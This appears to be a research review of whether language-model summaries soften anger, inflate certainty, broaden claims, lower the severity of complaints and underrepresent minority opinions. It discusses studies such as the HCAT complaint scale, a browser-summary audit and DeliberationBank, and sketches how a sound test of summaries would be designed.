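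The difference in length between a text and its summary can also distort this measure. Suppose a hundred-word letter contains one word from the list of negative emotions, "died", and a twenty-word summary replaces it with "distress". The share of negative words rises from 1 to 5 per cent, and the relative change is +1.33. By this measure the summary is far more emotional than the letter, although it no longer mentions a death. Subbiah and colleagues found that most of their scores rose from interview to summary, and suggest that the summaries may contain more information per word. But the psychology researchers who read some of the interviews in full consistently complained that the models omitted or glossed over weighty emotional events.

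The formula can still be useful for comparing groups. Subbiah and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether summaries treat Black and white men and women differently, and an effect of length that is the same for every group would cancel out in that comparison. The effect remains when measuring how much a summary has lost.

### Why sentiment is a poor stand-in for severity

Even a perfect sentiment score would measure the tone of a text rather than the severity of what it describes. Xia and colleagues measured negativity with a classifier for negative emotion, insults, sarcasm, strongly critical wording and rhetorical questions that belittle someone. It would probably rate the letter about the car park as more negative than the one about the mother's death. Krasitskii and colleagues warn that their classifiers may overlook irony and understatement, which matters here because people often write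 about the worst events with restraint.

A summary can also preserve severity but lose tone, or the reverse. The summary "One respondent, whose brother died waiting for an ambulance, wrote that the closure will kill people" reports the death and the warning in full, but it is calmer than the original letter, so a sentiment measure would record a loss. The summary "One respondent was outraged by the proposal" keeps the anger but omits the death, and it would score higher in a study of tone.

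### A severity scale from hospital complaints

Hospitals have long had to distinguish grave complaints from minor ones. The best-developed scale for this is probably the *Healthcare Complaints Analysis Tool* (HCAT), by Gillespie and Reader (2015), two psychologists at the London School of Economics. It sorts problems into seven categories, including safety, communication and "institutional processes", which covers delays and access to care. A coder rates the severity of each category from 0 (not present) to 3 (high).

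Each severity level has concrete examples. Under institutional processes, failing to return a patient's phone calls is low severity, failing to respond to a complaint is medium, and failing to respond to an emergency call is high. Under safety, a slight delay in diagnosis is low, missing a fracture is medium, and misdiagnosing a critical illness is high.

A separate scale for harm runs from 1 (minimal, such as a bruise) to 5 (catastrophic, such as a death), with 0 if the letter gives no information. The two scales are independent, so a dangerous medication error that somebody spots in time is a severe problem that may have caused no harm. Severity, as used for summaries, covers both the fault and the harm, so a test would need both scores.

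The tool would probably give the tenth clinic letter 3 for institutional processes, because a man was waiting for an ambulance, and 5 for harm, because he died. "Some respondents raised concerns about access" would get perhaps 1 for institutional processes and 0 for harm. "Respondents asked for engagement on the transition" would get 0 for both, because it no longer describes a problem with access. The scale can therefore detect neutral reframing as well as attenuation. The furious letter about parking would get about 1 for environment, where the manual's low-severity examples include a broken parking meter.

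Several of the manual's rules would suit a comparison of sources and summaries:

- Coders use only the words in the letter and don't judge whether the complaint is true.
- If a category appears at several levels of severity, they record the highest, so ordinary grumbles can't dilute a grave complaint in the way they dilute an average.
- They don't compare severity across categories, because a 3 for communication isn't equivalent to a 3 for safety. A test that compares each category in the letter with the same category in the summary can respect that rule.

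In *The Healthcare Complaints Analysis Tool*, the paper that accompanies the manual, Gillespie and Reader describe developing the scale by working through 1,081 complaints to British health trusts. They did this in four rounds, revising the examples until the last round required few changes. Then 14 people with postgraduate training in psychology took a five-hour course and coded 125 letters. Agreement on the categories and their severity ranged from 0.69 for safety to 0.91 for respect and patient rights, on a statistic where 1 is perfect agreement. A more conservative statistic gave 0.48 to 0.61. So people can apply the scale fairly consistently, but a single coder's score is not very reliable.

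The scale would need some changes before it could be used for consultations. It covers things that have already happened, whereas "Close this clinic and you will kill people" is a prediction, so it would need a score for predicted harm. The rule against inference could also lead coders to underrate harm that is understated. In the calm letter, the writer says that their mother died fifty minutes after the first call for an ambulance, but never that the delay killed her, so a strict coder might hesitate to record a catastrophic harm. The scale's examples are also about hospitals, but these are easy to change. O'Dowd, Lydon and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying hot spots for harm and blind spots across the care pathway*, used a version for family doctors that differs from the original only in the stages of care and the examples of severity. Someone planning a road could write examples about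 noise, lost trade and fatal collisions.

An organisation's own decisions are a cruder measure. *Using Text Mining Techniques to Identify Health Care Providers* draws on a Dutch contact point for complaints and treats referral to national inspectors as a sign of severity, since the contact point refers only potential major safety risks. To test summaries in a similar way, researchers could give staff either the complaint or its summary and count how many of each they refer. This would measure the practical effect of a loss of severity, but it would miss whatever the staff tend to overlook.

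### Can a model apply the scale?

Coding by hand is slow, so a model judge would be convenient. *Classifying Patient Complaints Using Artificial Intelligence–Powered Large Language Models* (Koh, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 1,816 complaints to clinics in Singapore that trained people had already coded with the family-doctor version of HCAT. On harm, the best model matched the human coders 75 per cent of the time. A program that always answered "minimal harm" would have done equally well, because the coders had put 75 per cent of the complaints in that class.

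Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of easy agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Across the three models, kappa was 0.11 to 0.18 for harm and 0.20 to 0.24 for severity, even though the researchers had told the models the correct category before asking about severity. All three matched the coders on severity less often than a program that always answered "medium" would have.

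The models were GPT-3.5 turbo, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are all old, and current models may do much better. The collection contained only one complaint of major harm and none of catastrophic harm, so the test doesn't show whether a model would recognise a death. Anyone using a newer model to judge severity should first compare it with trained people on a sample with many grave cases.

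The procedure may have been part of the problem. Koh and colleagues had each model summarise the complaint in one sentence, then use that summary to help classify it. If the summary toned the complaint down, the model may have scored the weaker version. The study didn't test for this, but a judge that summarises before it scores could repeat the fault it is supposed to detect.

### What would a sound test look like?

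People would have to do much of the scoring, and they should include those who wrote the comments, because only the writer knows how strongly they meant something. Each writer would rate their own comment for severity and intensity before seeing any summary, so that the summary couldn't influence the rating, and would then rate the summary on the same scales. If the summary covers many comments, the writer would first point to the passage that represents theirs. If there is no such passage, researchers should record an omission rather than a severity of 0, so that the results don't confuse leaving a comment out with weakening it.

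Authors aren't neutral, and some will feel that no summary does them justice, so the test also needs outside raters who use a scale like HCAT's. One group would score the comments and another the summaries, because a rater who has just read about the brother's death may read it into "concerns about access". Neither the authors nor the raters should know whether a person or a model wrote a summary.

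Comparing model summaries with human ones is essential, because any summary loses something. Suppose model summaries lower the severity ratings of severe comments by 1.5 points on average, and human summaries lower them by 0.5. Only the one-point difference is due to the model. If both lower the ratings by 1.5 points, the cause is summarising itself or the instructions, and replacing the model with a civil servant wouldn't help.

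Both summaries have to be the same length, because a sixty-word summary has room to mention a death that a thirty-word one may not. Researchers would have to reject summaries that are too long and ask again, because asking for a given length isn't enough. *Not too long do read* (2025), a study of very short summaries of scientific papers, found that every model it tested except Gemma 3 significantly exceeded the intended length.

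Selecting comments for their high severity ratings can also make the loss look larger than it is. Every rating contains some error, and the comments with the highest ratings are disproportionately those that a rater scored too high. If researchers compare the summaries with these same ratings, some severity will seem to disappear even if the summaries preserve it fully. Researchers can avoid this by selecting the comments with one set of ratings and measuring the change from another.

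Existing studies have carried out parts of this design. Xia and colleagues paired more than 41,000 summaries with their sources, but they measured anger and fear, had no human-written summaries for comparison, and accounted for length only by adjusting for article length in their statistical models. Krasitskii and colleagues compared training methods by having three people rate 50 pairs of summaries for neutrality.

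Subbiah and colleagues went further in asking people about content. Three psychology researchers read eight life-story interviews in full and rated the summaries, although they gave the same rating only 58 per cent of the time. The team dropped its questions about significant omissions because the raters had thought that the summaries covered the whole interview when they covered only one part. The interviewees didn't rate the summaries.

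It is feasible to have one group read the originals and another read the summaries. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) gave people either an original text or a version that had passed through a chain of 100 model calls, each told to share the important parts with the next. Readers of the relayed versions found them more polished and credible but felt less emotional resonance. However, 100 calls is far more than a single summary involves, and emotional resonance is not the same as severity.

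The materials for a small direct test may already exist. In a study by Koh and colleagues, trained coders scored the severity of 1,816 complaints, and three models condensed each complaint into a sentence. If those sentences are still available, coders could score them on the same scale, and the only new text needed would be some one-sentence summaries written by people.

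## Do summaries soften anger and strong claims?

Language models usually make news articles sound calmer when they summarise them, and they often make scientific claims sound more definite than the scientists did. A summary of a complaint could do both, turning a furious letter about something the writer only suspects into a calm statement that it happened.

### Three browsers and 13,777 news articles

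The best evidence on anger comes from Xia and colleagues' audit of web browsers. They collected 1,000 political articles from each of 15 American news outlets, five each from the left, centre and right. In February and March 2026, a program opened every article in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet and requested a summary using the browser's default method. After discarding failed attempts, very short articles and video pages, the researchers had 13,777 articles and 41,331 summaries, one per browser for each article. They gave the browsers no instructions about tone, so the summaries are what an ordinary user would get.

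The table gives the reduction and introduction rates for each feeling, in per cent.

| | Reduced (average) | Introduced (average) | Reduced by Edge | Reduced by Chrome | Reduced by Comet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 56.1 | 2.3 | 73 | 53 | 42 |
| Negativity | 34.8 | 8.8 | 36 | 37 | 31 |
| Fear | 21.2 | 11.7 | 27 | 20 | 17 |

The summaries reduced anger much more often than fear, and the browsers differed most on anger. All the browsers summarised the same articles, so the gap between Edge and Comet must come from the products, although the audit can't show whether the cause is the model, its hidden instructions or something else. Comet and Chrome added fear almost as often as they reduced it. Comet introduced fear in 14 per cent of articles that had none, Chrome in 15 per cent and Edge in 6 per cent.

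The angriest articles changed the most. GPT-5.2 labelled 791 articles as strongly angry, but only 249 of Comet's summaries, 118 of Chrome's and 37 of Edge's. Even if all those summaries came from strongly angry articles, Comet must have toned down at least 68 per cent of such articles, Chrome 85 per cent and Edge 95 per cent. Strong fear was preserved better: it appeared in 1,887 articles, and the number of summaries containing it ranged from 963 for Edge to 1,520 for Comet.

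These counts are approximate because the researchers checked the labels on only a few texts. The two people who labelled that sample agreed only 88 per cent of the time on anger and 83 per cent on fear. GPT-5.2 matched one of them 74 per cent of the time on fear and did a little better on anger, and the separate classifier for negativity scored 85 per cent. Errors that affect articles and summaries alike couldn't explain the fall from 791 cases of strong anger to 37, but a tendency to miss anger in short texts could explain some of it.

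Fear may survive better than anger because it depends more on the events than on the writer's voice. A summary that reports a shooting is still frightening without the writer's outrage. The results by topic fit this explanation. On crime, immigration and the Middle East, the browsers introduced fear about as often as they reduced it, but they reduced anger in at least half of the angry articles on every topic. Summaries of complaints might likewise preserve the severity of an event better than the intensity of the person describing it, though this is only a reasonable guess because the audit didn't measure severity.

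### The calmest browser was also the most accurate

Edge removed the most anger and also had the most accurate summaries. On average, the source article supported 88.3 per cent of the sentences in an Edge summary, compared with 83.4 per cent for Comet and 76.6 per cent for Chrome. One would expect this if a check for support does not penalise a summary for expressing something less strongly than the source does.

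Xia and colleagues also compared how the browsers worded their summaries of articles favourable to Republicans. In one example, Comet wrote that the article argued it was misleading to blame Donald Trump. Edge wrote that the article "discusses whether" Trump was responsible, then added that the article considered the criticism oversimplified. The first half of Edge's version is close to neutral reframing, because it turns an argument into a topic. In 3.5 per cent of cases, Edge introduced its summary as "neutral" unprompted.

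The summaries preserved opposition better than anger. They took a more neutral stance than the original for 22.6 per cent of the 4,203 articles critical of Republicans and 33.3 per cent of the 2,136 critical of Democrats. To understand the difference, the researchers read 20 articles and their 60 summaries. Criticism of Republicans tended to be an article's main point, so the summaries kept it, while criticism of Democrats was more often a secondary theme in an article praising Republicans, which made it easier to play down.

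A summary may therefore preserve a complaint fairly well when the whole letter is about a single grievance, but it could omit the one serious complaint in the fourth paragraph of a long, mostly positive letter.

### Some summaries became harsher

The browsers' summaries sometimes sounded more negative than the articles. Xia and colleagues read 70 articles that expressed no fear but whose three summaries all did, and 159 neutral articles whose three summaries were all negative. They found that the summaries had condensed the criticism into short, direct claims and dropped the hedges and mitigating context, but had mostly not invented anything.

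One MSNBC article had 20 paragraphs on the proposed "DOGE dividend checks", with detailed arithmetic and quotations from both sides, but the summaries opened with the claim that the payments would almost certainly not happen and had never been realistic. Summaries of another article changed the order of events. They began with a fire breaking out, whereas the article began with firefighters bringing it under control and then explained when it had started.

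So a browser can make a text less angry and more alarming at the same time.

### Better news can make a worse grievance

Xia and colleagues generally treat a reduction in anger, fear and negativity as an improvement. They cite research that found that partisan news increases polarisation, and that negative news lowers people's well-being and leads many of them to stop following the news. This is sensible for their purpose, because someone who wants to know what is in a tax bill loses little if the summary omits the columnist's indignation.

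They also count a less personal tone as better writing, and they code a text as personal if it contains the author's opinions, anecdotes or the stories of individuals. The browsers made 72.7 per cent of the personal articles less personal.

In a grievance, the opinions and anecdotes are the content. A patient's anger about a clinic closure is part of the dispute and the patient's story is the evidence, whereas a reporter's anger is a comment on somebody else's dispute. Suppose a model summarised the tenth clinic letter as "One respondent commented on ambulance waiting times." By the audit's standards, this would probably be an improvement in anger, fear, negativity and personal tone, but it would leave out the writer's brother and the prediction of more deaths.

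The researchers acknowledge part of this problem even for news. They note that emotional tone and emphasis often show readers how important or urgent an event is, and that a summary without them reflects the journalist's intentions less well.

### Praise gets toned down too

A study of product reviews suggests that models soften more than criticism, which makes it less likely that the softening is a way of protecting companies and officials. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN. A fifth model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers call any change of label a change of framing, but they measured sentiment.

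The labels changed in 21.86 per cent of cases on average. The table gives the overall rate for each model and the most common directions of change, as percentages of all summaries of that kind.

| Model | Reviews: any change | Positive to neutral | Negative to neutral | Interviews: any change | Negative to neutral | Neutral to negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0 | 7.4 | 3.9 | 24.8 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
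| Llama-3-8B | 14.5 | 6.7 | 2.8 | 21.9 | 8.9 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9 | 6.2 | 3.7 | 22.1 | 9.9 | 7.7 |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5 | 21.2 | 6.9 | 26.2 | 13.1 | 7.3 |

For all four models, the most common change in reviews was from positive to neutral. With GPT-3.5-turbo, 11.3 per cent of review summaries moved from positive or negative to neutral, and only 3.1 per cent moved away from neutral. The summaries seem to soften praise as well as complaints.

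The direction table alone doesn't show whether the summaries neutralise praise at a higher rate than criticism, because its percentages are shares of all reviews, not of the positive or negative ones. Online reviews are mostly favourable, so there is more praise to neutralise. If 70 per cent of the reviews were positive and 20 per cent negative, for example, GPT-3.5-turbo would have neutralised about 11 per cent of the positive reviews and about 20 per cent of the negative ones.

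The net shift towards neutral is much weaker for the interviews. GPT-3.5-turbo moved 13.1 per cent of them to neutral and 11.5 per cent away from it. Random labelling errors would also tend to produce nearly equal shifts in both directions, so the high overall rates for interviews may partly reflect such errors.

In one of the study's examples, the summary was harsher than the review. The reviewer called a Samsung tablet fun, fast and attractive, and still enjoyed it most of the time, but was returning it because of its small storage. GPT-3.5-turbo kept a clause of praise and used the rest of the summary to list the tablet's faults, and the label went from neutral to negative. As with the news articles that became more alarming, the model reported real criticism but dropped much of what balanced it.

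These models are small or old. The published version of the study, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), covers six models, including the larger Gemma-3-27B, but the average rate of altered sentiment did not improve. UC San Diego's article on the study, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, puts it at 26.5 per cent.

Summarizing many reviews can have a different effect from summarizing one. *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) compared TripAdvisor's AI summaries of 905 American hotels with 96,630 customer reviews. The summaries shifted towards praise rather than towards the middle, averaging 0.94 on a scale from −1 to +1, compared with 0.71 for the reviews. The gap was widest for hotels with low ratings or few reviews, where it reached about 0.45.

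Quan and Shen conclude that AI summaries soften negative feedback, but leaving it out could produce the same numbers. If 85 per cent of a hotel's reviews scored 0.95 and the rest scored −0.65, the average would be 0.71. A summary that described only the satisfied majority would score about 0.95 without toning down any complaint. The scoring program, VADER, also works from a list of emotional words, so a paragraph packed with compliments gets a very high score.

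### Claims that become more definite

Models tend to make claims sound more certain rather than softening them. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested whether models preserve a claim's original level of certainty. They used 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports, half of them chosen because they contained a word such as "suggests". Five models paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote the scientific sentences for *The New York Times* and simplified the radiology sentences for a patient.

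Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then judged whether each original or its new version sounded more certain. It judged each pair in both orders, to avoid favouring whichever text came first. To check its judgments, the researchers asked 129 people to compare 240 of the pairs. They often disagreed with one another, but the model's answers were closer to their average view than a typical individual's were (a rank correlation of 0.47 against 0.34).

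Certainty changed in 37.5 to 64 per cent of the scientific paraphrases, depending on the model, and in 44 to 75 per cent of the news versions. The medical rates were lower, at 12.5 to 38 per cent. In both fields, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-8B made claims more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made them less certain. In one case, a radiologist had listed a lung disease as a possible explanation for an abnormality, and Qwen3 presented it as the explanation.

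The exceptions included GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3, which strengthened and weakened science claims about equally often. On radiology, Llama 3.3 weakened claims more often than it strengthened them. Larger models were not reliably better at preserving certainty. Claude Opus 4.7 altered it in 55.7 per cent of the news versions, compared with 74.8 per cent for Haiku, but the full-sized GPT-5.4 altered it in 46.1 per cent, slightly more than the nano version. Only about a third of GPT-5.4's changes strengthened the claim.

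Belem and colleagues also had the models summarise, paraphrase or simplify whole documents instead of single sentences, and compared the claims that appeared in both versions. Across 500 scientific abstracts, certainty changed in 15 to 25 per cent of these claims, with 3 to 11 times as many increases as decreases. In radiology reports, it changed in only 2 to 5 per cent. The researchers haven't checked this part of their method against human judgements, so the evidence about actual summaries is weaker than the evidence about single sentences.

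An instruction to preserve certainty made the changes less one-sided but did much less to reduce their number. When it was combined with instructions to preserve meaning and avoid unsupported content, increases and decreases in certainty roughly balanced, but about 40 per cent of the scientific rewrites still differed in certainty from the original.

### Conclusions that become broader

A summary can also broaden a claim to cover more people or situations than its author intended. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three signs of a broader claim: a statement about a whole category of people instead of the study's participants, a change from past to present tense, and a recommendation where the original only described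 a result.

In one example, the original reported that two doses of a diabetes drug worked better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people receiving particular treatments. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as an effective and safe option for young people with type 2 diabetes.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this sort. When the researchers simply asked for summaries of the same abstracts, 89 of Llama 3.3's summaries contained one, as did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's, 46 of DeepSeek's, 40 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, 31 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 19 of Claude 2's.

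The paper correctly reports that none of the Claude models differed significantly from the originals, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet still doubled the number of broad conclusions and narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.064). ChatGPT-4.5 had 41 broad conclusions, only one more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and narrowly met the threshold (p = 0.047). It is safer to conclude that the Claude models did better than most, with stronger evidence for Claude 2 than for Claude 3.7.

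For 100 full medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries from GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries that experts had written for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95 per cent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). This is a ratio of odds, not probabilities, so if half of the experts' summaries contained a broad conclusion, about 83 per cent of the models' summaries would.

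Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds that a summary would broaden a claim, compared with a plain request. Reducing the randomness of the output to zero appeared to cut those odds by 76 per cent. But when Belem and colleagues did the same, changes in certainty became more common. A setting that limits the scope of claims may not preserve their certainty, so the two should be treated as separate problems. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that the broader claims often still contained words such as "may" and "suggests".

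### Calmer and more certain at once

The findings about anger and certainty are compatible, because a single summary can remove both anger and doubt. Suppose a woman writes to the health board, "I am sick with rage. I think the delay may have killed my husband, but nobody will show me the ambulance log." A model might summarise this as "A respondent said that an ambulance delay caused her husband's death." This summary omits her rage and her doubt but preserves the severity of her complaint, because it still reports the death.

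This summary could harm her case in a way that a bland one wouldn't. If the board checks the log and finds that the ambulance came quickly, she will seem to have made a false accusation, when she had only voiced a suspicion. The summary also omits the complaint she could probably prove, that nobody would show her the log.

None of these studies shows what would happen to her letter, because they used news reports and scientific abstracts rather than dissent. Journalists and scientists write for strangers, follow the conventions of their professions and rarely describe their own injuries. Still, some of the findings seem more likely than others to apply to dissent.

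The loss of anger seems likely to recur in other summaries, since it appeared in all three browsers and across every topic and political leaning in the audit. The gain in certainty is harder to predict because it depends on how certain the source was. Most of the models in the study by Belem and colleagues strengthened 50 to 75 per cent of the most tentative scientific sentences, but they also weakened 20 to 50 per cent of the most definite ones. Summaries may therefore weaken a warning as definite as "Close this clinic and you will kill people", even if they add certainty on average and may make a hesitant witness sound confident.

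The content of an accusation might also matter. Zahraei and colleagues found that models added hedges to factual claims they tended to reject, such as health misinformation. Belem and colleagues found almost no similar link between a model's beliefs and its treatment of scientific findings. Nobody has established which result applies better to accusations against a hospital or a ministry, which a model may be unable to judge true or false.

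Generalisation could weaken a complaint, even though it strengthens a scientific claim. When a model turns "The drug reduced symptoms in 60 patients" into "The drug reduces symptoms," it replaces a particular past result with a general statement in the present tense, which is a stronger claim. Turning "The ambulance took fifty minutes and my mother died" into "Ambulance delays affect patients" makes the same change, but the complaint becomes weaker because it now seems to be an opinion about the ambulance service rather than an account of a death.

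### Do readers decide differently?

Experiments with shoppers suggest that the tone of a summary can change decisions. For the published version of the framing study, researchers recruited 70 people to read either product reviews or model-written summaries of them, and asked whether they would buy the products. According to UC San Diego, people who read the summaries said yes in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent for those who read the original reviews. The difference is 32 percentage points, or about 60 per cent in relative terms, although the university describes it as being 32 per cent more likely to buy.

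The researchers chose examples with extreme changes, such as a negative review with a positive summary. The result shows how much a badly distorted summary can matter, but it would be wrong to expect a typical summary to have as large an effect.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, had more control over the wording because they rewrote Amazon's real AI summaries by hand. The summaries were for a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and some bin bags, and each product got a positive and a negative version covering the same features. In a preregistered experiment, 278 people imagined buying each product for a friend. They saw the product description, then either the summary or four customer reviews, then whichever they hadn't yet seen, and rated the product on a five-point scale at each stage.

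On average, the summary moved people's attitudes 0.64 points in the direction of its sentiment. Negative summaries had more effect than positive ones, especially when people saw them before the reviews. For someone with an average prior rating, the paper's statistical model predicts that a negative summary shown first would lower the rating by about 1.5 points, while a positive one would raise it by about 0.3. If the descriptions had already left people fairly well disposed towards the products, part of the difference may be because ratings had more room to fall than to rise.

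If officials respond to complaints in the same way, toning down a negative summary would remove the version most likely to change their minds. That is a big assumption, because officials, unlike a shopper choosing bin bags, have expertise, legal duties and sometimes a preferred outcome. The experiment also compared opposites, such as cameras with fast and slow autofocus, so it doesn't show how strongly readers would react to a milder description of the same fault.

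The influence of the summaries depended on whether people read them first or second, while the reviews were about equally influential in either position. When the two disagreed, people sided more with the reviews. They also rated the reviews as more helpful, even when the summary had done more to shape their judgement. An official who reads a softened summary and then a few of the original letters may therefore correct the first impression, if those letters include the serious ones.

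## Do summaries of many opinions drop minority objections?

When language models summarise hundreds of opinions at once, they represent minority opinions slightly less well than the rest. A minority opinion may be one that few people hold or one with unusual content, and neither kind is necessarily an objection. The research is therefore better evidence about coverage and omission than about lost dissent, and it doesn't measure severity.

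### 3,000 opinions and 18 models

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, collected 3,000 opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions. Five questions had two sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees. The other five were open, such as how AI had changed people's lives. Five models then wrote 750 summaries of groups of these opinions, and 4,500 more people judged them, six for each summary. Every judge first wrote down their own opinion on the question, then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

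- representativeness, or how far it reflected the judge's own opinion
- informativeness, or how much useful information it gave
- neutrality, or how balanced and impartial it was
- policy approval, or whether the judge would approve of policymakers using it.

The researchers call this collection DeliberationBank. They couldn't ask people to rate every summary against every opinion, so they used 80 per cent of the ratings to train a small language model, DeliberationJudge, to do it. It takes a question, one person's opinion and a summary, and predicts the four ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

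They then used DeliberationJudge to score summaries by 18 models, all from 2025 or earlier, against each of the opinions the models had summarised. They had asked the models only for "an overall summary of the comments", with percentages instead of head counts, and hadn't mentioned minority views, so the results show what the models do by default. Average scores across the four qualities ranged only from 0.55 for the smallest model to 0.62 for GPT-5 Mini.

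### Who counts as a minority?

Zhu and colleagues defined minorities in two ways. To identify self-declared minorities, they collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about the Trump administration's tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. They asked the writers whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the US, and counted anyone who answered "yes" as a minority.

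They also looked for opinions with unusual content, using a standard method called Local Outlier Factor (LOF). It compares how crowded the space is around an opinion's embedding with how crowded it is around the nearest neighbours:

LOF(x) = average density around the k nearest neighbours of x / density around x

Density is roughly 1 divided by the average distance from a point to its k nearest neighbours. Suppose an opinion is 0.6 away from its neighbours on average, and those neighbours are 0.3 away from theirs. The densities are 1.67 and 3.33, so the LOF is 2. An ordinary opinion has an LOF of about 1, and one with a much higher value is an outlier.

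The two definitions mostly cover different people, with an overlap of less than 10 per cent. Someone may believe that most Americans disagree with them about tariffs and still write much the same thing as hundreds of others. People can also be outliers without disagreeing with anybody, such as one person who wrote about using AI to help ferment kombucha.

LOF can also miss a small group with a serious grievance. If forty bereaved families wrote similar letters to the health board, each letter would have close neighbours. If LOF compared each letter with its 20 nearest neighbours, it might not flag any of the forty as outliers, even among ten thousand responses.

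The table shows how far the average representativeness score for each minority fell below the average for everyone else. The last column converts this gap into steps on the original five-point scale. One point on DeliberationJudge's scale equals eight of those steps, because the researchers stretched the scale to fit in a second task, in which people compared two summaries.

| Group | Gap (0 to 1) | Gap in rating steps |
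|---|---|---|
| Self-declared minority, tariffs | up to 0.08 | up to 0.64 |
| Self-declared minority, AI | about 0.02 | about 0.16 |
| Outliers, the two questions | 0.03 and 0.04 | 0.24 and 0.32 |
| Random groups of the same size | 0.001 to 0.002 | about 0.01 |

Even the largest gap is less than one step, which is the difference between "partially represented" and "mostly represented". A gap of 0.64 steps could mean that every minority opinion lost a little detail. But it could also mean that about one in five of them fell from "mostly represented" to "not represented", while the rest were represented as well as anyone else's. For outliers, the equivalent figure would be about one in ten. The averages don't show which of these happened, although the difference would matter a great deal to the people whose opinions were left out.

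Zhu and colleagues suggest that the gap was larger for tariffs because fewer people declared themselves a minority on that question, which made their views easier to overlook. This is plausible, but the questions also differed in form, since one had two sides and the other was open-ended.

### A consistent gap, but only one judge

The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. When the researchers looked for outliers on all ten original questions, every model represented them less well, with average gaps between 0.031 and 0.040, compared with 0.001 for random groups. The paper describes the bias as 34.4 times larger than the random one, but that ratio means little because the difference between random groups should be close to zero.

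However, DeliberationJudge scored all 18 models, so their results are not 18 independent confirmations. Its scores have a correlation of only about 0.48 with people's ratings. Random errors would mostly cancel out over hundreds of opinions, but if DeliberationJudge systematically tends to give oddly worded opinions low scores, all 18 models will appear to neglect outliers.

General-purpose models were worse judges, with the best reaching a correlation of about 0.20 in the same comparison. But DeliberationJudge might not work on an agency's own consultation. On two new topics, phones in schools and flexible working, its rank correlation with people's ratings of representativeness fell from 0.47 to 0.20. Also, the training ratings came from people judging summaries of other people's opinions, so nobody rated how a summary treated their own comment.

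The study also has no human-written summaries for comparison. An outlier differs from most of the collection, so a careful civil servant's summary would probably match it less well too. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) does compare models with human writers, though in an artificial setting. Simulated lawmakers from six Swiss parties debated 12 proposals that went to a popular vote, and a model wrote short statements meant to bridge their differences. These statements generally covered more of the viewpoints within a party than the party's own press release did. But press releases are supposed to present a united front, so it is easy to cover more viewpoints than they do.

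Neutrality makes up a quarter of each model's overall score, which could reward summaries that soften objections. Some raters may have taken neutrality to mean only that a summary shouldn't take sides, and so wouldn't have marked down an accurate report of an angry objection. Others may have preferred "concerns about access" to "wrote that the closure will kill people" because it sounds more balanced. Zhu and colleagues attribute the high overall rank of one model, Qwen3-32B, mainly to its neutrality. The minority gaps are unaffected because they depend only on representativeness, but an agency that chose a model by its overall score might be choosing one that softens objections.

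The top representativeness rating is for a summary that includes all the information in a comment. The scale has no separate rating for a summary that covers the right subject too mildly, so it doesn't measure force either.

An early version of the paper also reported that summaries were sensitive to the order of the comments. A later version tested this with GPT-5 Mini and a version of Qwen3, on lists of 500 and 1,000 comments, and found no consistent advantage for any position in the list. Other work, including *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), still repeats the original claim.

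### Speakers in the middle of a debate

Order does matter in summaries of parliamentary debates. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) tested whether summaries by five models included each speaker's arguments under the right name. The models summarised 50 European Parliament debates, containing 1,242 speeches from 2005 and 2006.

Ordinary scores are bad at detecting this, as Cunningham and colleagues show with an invented debate. John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls this a waste of money, and Ringo would rather buy pastries. BERTScore gives 0.72 to a summary that swaps John's and Paul's positions, but only 0.62 to a legitimate paraphrase. The researchers therefore had another model reconstruct each speaker's argument from the summary alone, then compared each reconstruction with the original speech. This method narrowly ranks the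 paraphrase above the swap, with scores of 0.56 and 0.50.

Three experts checked 30 of the reconstructions from real debates and judged 96 per cent of them accurate. The next table gives the average scores that the study's regression implies for speakers at different points in a debate, when the researchers gave each language model the whole debate and a plain request for a summary.

| Model | First speaker | Middle | Last speaker |
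|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

With Claude Sonnet 4, a speaker in the middle scored less than half as much as the first speaker. Phi-4 and Gemma 3, much smaller models, omitted many of the middle speakers. With GPT-5, scores were far more even across speakers.

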